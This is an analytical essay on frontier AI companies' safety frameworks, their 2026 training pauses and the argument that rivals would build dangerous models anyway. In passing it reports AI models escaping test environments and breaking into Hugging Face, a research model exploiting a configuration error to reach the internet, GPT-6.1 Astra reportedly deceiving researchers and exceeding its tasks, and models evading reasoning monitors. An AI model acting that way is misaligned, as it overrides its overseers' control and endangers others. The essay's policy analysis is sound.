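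That last change can decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year but would now be only threefold without AI's help, perhaps because new computer chips are scarce. With AI's help, it is ninefold again. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, which would have been enough under version 3.1. Version 3.4 would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic made the change because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI that only makes up for a slowdown may just keep the old trend going. This is reasonable, but it means AI could be responsible for half of all progress without an acceleration that counts.

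The threshold itself frames AI progress as an external trend, a rate that Anthropic will "observe or expect". But Anthropic trains some of the models whose progress it is measuring, and those models write a growing share of its code. Anthropic could help keep the rate below the threshold by giving AI less of its research to do or by training its next model later, but the definition omits both options.

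There is still a good argument for measuring the rate of progress, because part of the danger comes from the speed of the whole field, whoever is responsible for it. The test about replacing Anthropic's staff also directly concerns the company's own models. The acceleration test is harder to apply because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, so Anthropic has to estimate this itself. If it waits to observe a doubling, much of the acceleration it wanted to guard against will already have happened. The word "expect" at least allows Anthropic to act earlier, based on a forecast.

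### One model under two versions

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could do so much AI research that the company expects a 1,300-fold gain in the coming year. The best sustained rate before AI began to help was 35-fold a year, and Anthropic would expect the same rate now without AI. The model is therefore past the threshold for dramatic acceleration in both versions 2.2 and 3.4 of the policy. Anthropic's security can keep out criminals but not a state's best hackers.

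Under version 2.2, such a model needed protection against theft by states, and probably also a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from any harmful goals the model had to an acceptable level. Anthropic's detailed instructions for inadequate safeguards covered only ASL-3, one level lower. At that level, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. If Anthropic treated the higher level the same way, the result would depend on its rivals as follows.

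| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close to having such a model | Pause until security is adequate | Delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| All those that are close have strong safeguards | Pause until security is adequate | Delay until it matches them |
| One that is close has weak safeguards | Pause, or use the footnote to lower the requirements | No delay required |
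| It cannot tell | Pause until security is adequate | No delay required |

In the third row, Anthropic could have gone ahead under either version. Under version 2.2, it would have had to invoke an exception to its own rule and acknowledge the overall danger. Version 3.4 has no such rule, but Anthropic would have to report on the risk and, if it relied on a marginal risk analysis, make the four disclosures.

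The last row shows a larger difference. Anthropic needed a reason to continue under version 2.2, but under version 3.4 it has a duty to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, and companies tend to keep such evidence secret.

Both versions have a further way out, because the board can amend the policy after consulting the trust. It did so in February 2026.

### Promise or plan

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, considers the old promises a mistake. He argues that nobody knows enough to specify in advance when pausing alone would do good, so a company that binds itself may have to make a sacrifice that helps no one. He also expects that a company pausing alone today would look alarmist and would help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. Williams and Freund mention another argument for the change, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find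 that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could lead to very expensive safeguards or a halt.

Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. Mowshowitz mentions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Karnofsky has a private document describing when he would favour one. But Mowshowitz understands him to say that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it cannot prevent the theft of its models, even past the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

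Mowshowitz welcomes the new version's honesty, and thinks it much better to abandon a commitment openly than to break it quietly on the day of a release. But he objects that people relied on the old version, with some deciding whether to support Anthropic or work there partly on the belief that it would stop if it had to. He expects the reversal to make agreements between AI companies and governments harder, and fears that rivals' behaviour will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead.

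Much of the anger concerns how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. When a critic complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that Anthropic had drawn clear lines, not that it would never move them.

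Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy in every version. That is a weaker defence than it seems, because a promise to pause when pausing becomes expensive is worth very little if the company can withdraw it because of the expense. Even Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wants the company to face the consequences of having made the promise.

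Williams and Freund were at first negative about version 3 but became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to a Risk Report. They also object that Anthropic still largely judges its own work. They say it could, for example, have promised a minimum number of safety staff or required the board's consent before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. But they had never thought a pause was likely, and they value the new reports, particularly the information about models in internal use.

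Williams and Freund see three choices that Anthropic had: to keep its promise and fall behind, to keep it and then use the footnote, or to drop it and explain why. They prefer the last. Anthropic also had a fourth option, which was to keep the pause as its normal response, move the exception from a footnote to the main text, and require the board's approval and the four disclosures whenever it used the exception. Williams and Freund object that using the footnote would tempt Anthropic to understate its marginal risk. That objection applies to the fourth option too, but it applies equally to version 3, which also lets Anthropic proceed based on a marginal risk analysis.

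### The pause of summer 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that found that no pause was necessary. Around the start of September the company disclosed the several-week training pause that followed its security incidents.

The two statements need not contradict each other, because a Risk Report describes the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the pause affected unreleased models that were still in training. But a reader who relied on the August report to learn whether Anthropic was about to pause anything would have reached the wrong conclusion.

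None of the scenarios in Appendix A concerns a security incident, so the pause appears to have been voluntary, of the kind Anthropic had said in April it would "strongly consider". This is some evidence against the view that it would press on almost regardless. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period" at a significant cost. Several weeks is short by most standards, but the delay was important enough for Anthropic to disclose to investors.

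Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could have resumed training after a pause only once it had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place, so outsiders would have known the conditions for resuming. Version 3.4 sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause and leaves that decision to the company.

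## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the 2026 pause over Astra

OpenAI also paused training in the summer of 2026. Unlike Anthropic, it still had a written instruction to halt development of sufficiently dangerous models, and that summer its model Astra reached the level at which the instruction applies.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

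| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
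| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development, and have sufficient safeguards before deploying it | Halt development until it has specified safeguards for this level, and have sufficient safeguards during development |

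Before a deployment, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk.

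With both reports, the group has three "decision points":

- It can recommend deployment, if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.
- It can ask for further evaluation of the safeguards.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend different conditions for deployment or better safeguards.

The list doesn't include advising OpenAI not to release the model. The group can still effectively block a release by repeatedly finding the safeguards insufficient, because OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model without sufficient ones. But it has to respond to a weak proposal by suggesting what would make the deployment acceptable. OpenAI also tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe harm. Advisers who thought no available safeguard would be enough would have to go beyond the listed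 options to say so.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision. OpenAI uses the phrase "go/no-go decisions" here, so the executive can explicitly refuse, though the advisers cannot. The executive also appoints the group's members and can decide without them, since the group has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

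*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, describes version 2 as better organised than its predecessor but "not much of a commitment" in substance, because OpenAI rarely says how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The complaint is fair, since the document's central test is "sufficiently minimize" and OpenAI attaches no number to it.

### What changed after 2023

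OpenAI (2023) introduced the framework that December with four risk levels, from low to critical, and scored each model before and after applying safeguards. Only a model scoring "medium" or below after safeguards could be deployed. In a summary written for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) restated the rule that only models scoring "high" or below after safeguards could be developed further.

This rule was easier to apply than the present one because the score alone determined the outcome. But the scoring method was poor. OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions can do badly on such a test while keeping the underlying knowledge, which anyone who got past the refusals could use in full. Version 2 drops this "flawed approach", and OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately. This should produce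 better evidence but makes the outcome depend more on judgement.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. In 2023, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests would have counted as critical, and OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. With the category removed, a model's ability to persuade can no longer trigger a halt under the framework. OpenAI now deals with persuasion mainly through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds the reasons for the change unconvincing, and reports that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to evaluate them, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

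Under version 2, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. This only requires OpenAI to describe the safeguards, which is much easier than building them. A separate passage closes most of this gap by requiring Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development. But the appendix gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

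The introduction to version 2 also presents OpenAI's own release schedule as an external trend. OpenAI writes that "Our environment is changing in four key ways" and lists as one of them that it can now develop and deploy better models more often than ever. The rules that follow are plainly about OpenAI's models, so the wording does little harm there, but it fits a document that is much more about preparing for a capability than about whether to create it.

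### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Section 4.3 of the framework covers the possibility that another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that this could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, on three conditions:

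- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets depends on the rival's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model refuses 10%. OpenAI could lower its refusal rate to 20% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the first condition could then prevent this, and OpenAI would judge its own marginal risk. The public acknowledgement is probably the strongest restraint. Anthropic requires its board's approval when such a comparison plays a major role in a decision, whereas section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework doesn't mention the board.

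The framework requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is still being developed, so lowering that requirement could also shorten a halt in development. OpenAI did not invoke section 4.3 in any of its three August and September posts about Astra's hacking ability.

Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if section 4.3 is not invoked. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which is the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. OpenAI does not have to announce anything about this comparison, but the baseline does at least exclude its own earlier models.

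### Astra, from July to September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, which OpenAI was still developing, was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would eventually release the model, and that the pause might be the first public example of a leading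 developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI revealed a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that its models were behaving as intended.

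OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum of money. Its most specific figure was for monitoring, which it estimated needed extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The percentage varied a great deal between workloads.

The monitoring system also has a clearer stopping rule than the framework does. When it raises its most serious type of alert, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. The framework has no comparable deadline for deciding about a whole model.

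On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. It explained the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and confirmed there that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended web browser and combined them into a working attack that took control of the computer running it. In a well-protected operating system, Astra had gone from an ordinary user's access to full control.

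In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI would at first limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

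These are large improvements, but OpenAI didn't state what result would have been too low, so a reader can't tell whether 91.5% met a threshold set in advance. Monitoring of the models' written reasoning had also become less reliable. In a safety overview of the released model, OpenAI reported that models of Astra's class could evade this monitoring, at least when testers told them to try. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company called the decline serious. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first warning that it might be Critical.

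### Did the framework require a pause?

On the day of that first warning, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". This is partly right, since Version 2 of the framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Suspending the Astra work that lacked those safeguards was a reasonable way to comply.

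For a model that has actually reached Critical, though, the framework requires a halt, not a slowdown. OpenAI apparently never halted all work on Astra in response to its rating. It could argue that on 7 August it only suspected Astra had reached Critical, and that it had specified the safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating. It could also argue that the security controls it listed on 7 August already met the condition for continuing.

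Both defences are plausible, but under either one the instruction to halt would almost never apply. OpenAI never announced that it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the situation the halt was written for. It confirmed the danger and declared it manageable in the same post, four days after restarting a training run for future versions of the model. If a company can wait to confirm a rating until its safeguards are ready, it will never have to halt. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed the finding for this reason. The tests took time, and tightening security on suspicion was more cautious than waiting for proof.

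OpenAI gives a different reason for the two-week stop in reinforcement learning. It says it wanted to secure its training systems after the Hugging Face incident. The framework doesn't require a pause after a security incident, so the most complete stop of the summer was voluntary, like Anthropic's.

The Astra pause is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop. OpenAI interrupted expensive work, held back its largest run and accepted a continuing cost for monitoring while its competitors carried on. The pause is much weaker evidence that OpenAI was deciding whether Astra should exist or be released to the public. The company focused on improving the safeguards and assumed that release would follow once they had improved. For later models, it promised only "a willingness to slow down".

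### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to launch the next version of Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reports that the *New York Times* also attributed the cancellation to safety standards.

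OpenAI decided not to deploy a finished or nearly finished product that had a launch date. The reported problems concern the model's behaviour, not a new level of ability. Such evidence is relevant under the framework, because a developer can rely on a model's good values as a safeguard only if the model shows very few signs of deception. Even so, the three decision points would not have led the advisory group to recommend cancelling the launch, a choice that belongs to the executive.

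OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but continued the line of models. In November it described GPT-6.1 Astra as one of several models it had held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. By then it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical for hacking. For customers, the cancellation meant waiting some weeks for a better-behaved successor. The cancellation was still significant, since the company could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with more monitoring and a warning.

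### The promised rewrite

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Press accounts made the change sound more drastic. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as admitting that its rulebook was outdated and "rewriting the whole thing", and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also described a rewrite. OpenAI itself described an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework.

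OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the framework by early December 2026, so it passed the Critical threshold without the update it had expected to make first. Its legal compliance document of May 2026 is still based on the existing framework, as OpenAI (2026) explained when publishing it, and the ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra use the same three categories.

OpenAI has instead published parts of a new approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to put it into practice. Such a rule would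 require a safety decision while a model is being built, much earlier than a review before release. But because the proposal applies to "continuing" a run, its wording doesn't cover the decision to start one.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. This improves on version 2, which ties its decision points to deployments, by adding a regular checkpoint between research and wider use inside the company. But a model enters the research stage without an equivalent review. During that stage, OpenAI relies on isolation, constant monitoring and a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

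The same document disclosed another pause. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The incident came less than a month after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The new monitoring had worked in this case, but the security measures that OpenAI had strengthened over the summer had still left a gap.

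Outsiders now have a somewhat better chance of checking such decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. However, the assessors cannot veto a decision, because the framework leaves the final say with OpenAI's leadership and board.

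OpenAI has been more willing to discuss stopping as a decision that many parties make together. In a statement on AI policy, it promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Its October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for leading developers and governments to set the pace of frontier development together. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Such limits would go further than any safeguard in the framework, because they would rule out building some models. OpenAI presents them as a starting point for shared standards and has not made them a rule for its own next training run.

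## The argument that rivals would build it anyway

Developers that support shared limits on AI, but will not adopt them alone, usually defend this position with a claim about replacement by rivals: if one firm abstains, others will supply the same product and the harm will occur anyway. The full argument goes like this:

1. Rivals will reach the dangerous capability regardless of what this firm does.
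2. The firm's abstention would therefore not lower the total risk.
3. A careful firm at the front does lower the total risk, for example by setting standards that others copy.
4. So abstaining is no better than building, and may be worse.

Even if the first two premises are true, they show only that abstaining is no better than building. A firm also needs the third premise to conclude that abstaining would be worse, or to justify competing for the lead when it could follow a few months behind. The argument is also the best defence of external-trend framing, because a firm whose choices had no effect on AI development could reasonably treat it as external.

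### Would rivals get there regardless?

Even people who want to shut down the whole industry accept much of the first premise. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if OpenAI closed, then Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Chinese developer DeepSeek or someone else "would destroy the world in its stead". It says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, probably could not close the company, since OpenAI and Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a summer 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, many of the best Chinese models are also open. Anyone can download such a model, and its developer cannot take it back.

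The argument is weakest in its claim that rivals would build the technology "regardless". A company in third place can point to two existing models that already do what its own will do, but the company in first place can only forecast what its rivals will build, and those rivals are partly reacting to it. The same essay mentions people who said they were so scared of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they felt they had to start their own frontier companies and get there first. These stories are second-hand, but if they are true, the fear that somebody else would build dangerous AI has led more companies to build it.

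A proponent of this argument can reply that one firm's restraint would delay the technology by a few months at most. But OpenAI has urged defenders to use the leading labs' temporary advantage, which suggests that even a short delay is useful. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

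### How rivals' models enter company frameworks

Some company policies already contain a smaller version of the second premise, that abstaining would not lower the total risk. In an October 2025 brief for GovAI, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. Only Anthropic and OpenAI, whose clauses let them relax their own safeguards if a rival's are weaker, gave reasons. The other four were Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, at least three of which have since revised their frameworks.

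Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it still considers rivals when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The company argues that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk from releasing its own "is likely low". It can also judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches what others give to similar models.

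This comparison has limits. According to a footnote, Google DeepMind measures its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a rival's model cannot keep Google's below a threshold and can only make the company more willing to release a model that has crossed one. For models that might escape control or automate AI research, Google DeepMind leaves rivals' models out of its list of factors for judging deployment safeguards, though it still makes the comparison for security. That makes sense, because a criminal can switch from one company's model to another's, whereas a second model that might escape control adds to the danger.

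Under Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because a terrorist could use either one. A model that was critical on its own would therefore fall below the threshold once another company built an equally dangerous one.

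Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its first framework in April 2026, largely fixes this. The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Meta defines this as being a material factor in the catastrophe, and two models can both be material factors in the same one. The old test still applies in one of the two ways a model can become critical, the one for deployments whose risk Meta cannot reduce.

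But in the same revision, Meta softened the outcomes attached to its risk levels. In its earlier framework, Meta promised that if a critical risk could not be reduced, "we will stop development". The change log shows that Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and, for the level below, "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may still continue developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, so it would in effect have to stop developing a model that failed this test. However, stopping is no longer a named outcome. The only listed options for the executives who rule on a deployment are to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve it.

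Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, considers how much a model adds to available tools and information, including models anyone can download. It also has the clearest stopping rule of the four. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it will pause both development and deployment, with no exception for what rivals are doing. The pause lasts until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". This wording presents safety progress as an outside trend too, although Microsoft would presumably be doing some of the work.

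Amazon does not appear to have replaced its framework of February 2025. The framework's thresholds for weapons and hacking depend on how much a model helps beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Senior leaders review the safeguards as part of a "go/no-go decision" about launching a model, but Amazon does not promise to stop developing one.

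### Would the total risk stay the same?

The best case for the second premise is a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon. If he can get it from a rival's model, a company that refuses him has only sent him elsewhere. Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitive, but they argue that it holds only under conditions that may well fail:

- The terrorist has to know that the rival's model can help him. He may only have heard of the most famous one.
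- He has to be able to switch easily. A downloadable model may need computing power and skills that he lacks.
- The two models must be no more useful together than either is alone. In practice, each may be good at a different part of the job.

The argument fits other kinds of harm even less well. If chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice or worsen users' delusions, the harm grows with the number of people using unsafe chatbots. Someone harmed by one company's chatbot might not otherwise have used another's. Models that escape human control might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

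A company that wants to rely on a rival's weaker safeguards must therefore establish three things, and Williams and colleagues consider each difficult.

The company must first determine whether the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold. Developers struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

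The company must then determine whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker, which is hard because companies keep some safeguards secret and two quite different methods can work equally well. Finally, it must show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk, which requires deciding how large an increase is meaningful. The frameworks do not explain how companies carry out these steps.

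The errors are also likely to favor weaker safeguards. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates a rival's safeguards can justify spending less on its own safeguards, and commercial pressure makes both mistakes tempting.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could then erode. In a race to the bottom, one careless company relaxes its safeguards and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. The slower way is a series of small steps that each look harmless. Suppose that five companies each make four releases a year, and each release raises the total risk by 2%. After a year, the 20 releases have raised the total by almost half, though no company approved an increase of more than 2% at a time.

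It is fair to reply that safeguards cost time and money, and that paying for ones that protect nobody is wasteful. Williams and colleagues accept this in principle, but add that strict safeguards can also pay for themselves by attracting customers, preparing a company for regulation and protecting its reputation after an accident. Their brief relies on reasoning and examples, so it cannot show how often companies misjudge their rivals or whether these clauses have lowered standards.

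The brief is about relaxing safeguards, but its objections apply even more strongly to the decision to build. A company can at least test a rival's released model before relaxing a filter, but before starting a training run it has to compare a model that does not exist with rivals' models that may not exist either.

### A worked example

Suppose four rivals each have an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that none causes one is 0.99⁴, or 96.06%, so the total risk is 3.94%. A fifth firm, also with a 1% risk, is deciding whether to join them.

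| What the fifth firm does | Each rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 1% | 3.94% |
| Joins, with no effect on the others | 1% | 4.90% |
| Joins, and the others speed up to compete | 1.3% | 6.05% |
| Joins, and the others copy its safety practices | 0.7% | 3.74% |

A marginal risk assessment with a fixed baseline compares the first two rows, which gives an increase of 0.96 percentage points. That calculation assumes the firm has no effect on its rivals, which is what the two sides disagree about. The real increase is more than twice as large if the firm makes its rivals hurry, while its entry reduces the risk if it makes them more careful.

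The example also shows how much the third premise requires. Just to keep the total risk unchanged, the entering firm's influence would have to cut each rival's risk from 1% to about 0.75%. A firm with half its rivals' risk, 0.5%, would still have to bring each of them down to about 0.88%, because its own risk adds to the total.

The second premise is just as demanding when a firm that is already in the race considers leaving. If one of five such firms drops out, the total risk falls from 4.90% to 3.94%, unless the remaining four become more dangerous, perhaps by hiring its researchers and taking over its customers. To cancel the whole benefit, the risk from each would have to rise to about 1.25%. This could happen, but a company would need evidence to claim that it would.

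These numbers are invented, and the risks may not be independent. The fifth model would add much less than 0.96 points if the only danger were a criminal who could use any of the models equally well, and more than 0.96 points if one escaped model could make another more dangerous.

### Does a careful firm make the others safer?

Developers differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. If some company is going to lead the field, it seems better that it be one with a high grade. Good practices can also spread, as when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one.

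Bad practices may spread between companies as easily as good ones. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened its exception for cases where rivals have weak safeguards. By the end of April 2025, according to the dates in the GovAI brief, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published frameworks that took competitors' models into account in some way. The timing does not prove that any of them copied Anthropic, and they may all have responded to the same commercial pressure. But timing doesn't prove that companies copied good practices from each other either, and a company that takes credit for spreading those should consider whether it also spread bad ones.

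Some of the labs' own researchers doubt the third premise. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

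These are opinions, but they come from people who know a good deal about the subject, and Hubinger and Pachocki have reasons to defend their employers. The opinions point to a gap in the premise. A company can be more careful than all its rivals and still not be careful enough, and it has to keep up with those rivals to stay at the front. Each company is also judging its own case. Several developers could sincerely believe that the world is safer with them in the lead, but at most one can be the safest.

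### The same reasoning outside AI

Philosophers discussed this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has a young family and cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job would go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only the results matter, George should apparently take the job. Williams rejected this reasoning because it ignores people's special responsibility for what they do themselves, as opposed to what others do, and would require George to set aside convictions central to his life.

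The objection fits an employee better than a company, because a company has no conscience to betray. Coxon, who left Anthropic to avoid contributing to the race, was in something like George's position. The story also differs from the developers' argument because George would reduce the harm by working more slowly than his replacement, while a frontier developer proposes to reduce it by working at least as fast as its competitors.

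Jonathan Glover, who took consequences more seriously than Williams did, begins his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* with a similar scientist. In the paper's best-known example, 100 armed bandits come to a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each clearly leaves one person hungry. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still end up with nothing, but each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, because nobody can notice the loss of one bean. Glover divides the harm, so that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it.

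This is a good reply to a developer that says its own addition to the risk is too small to matter. It does not answer the claim that a rival would cause the same harm, because refusing would then not directly reduce the harm. Whether refusing helps would depend on its side effects, such as whether it encourages others to refuse.

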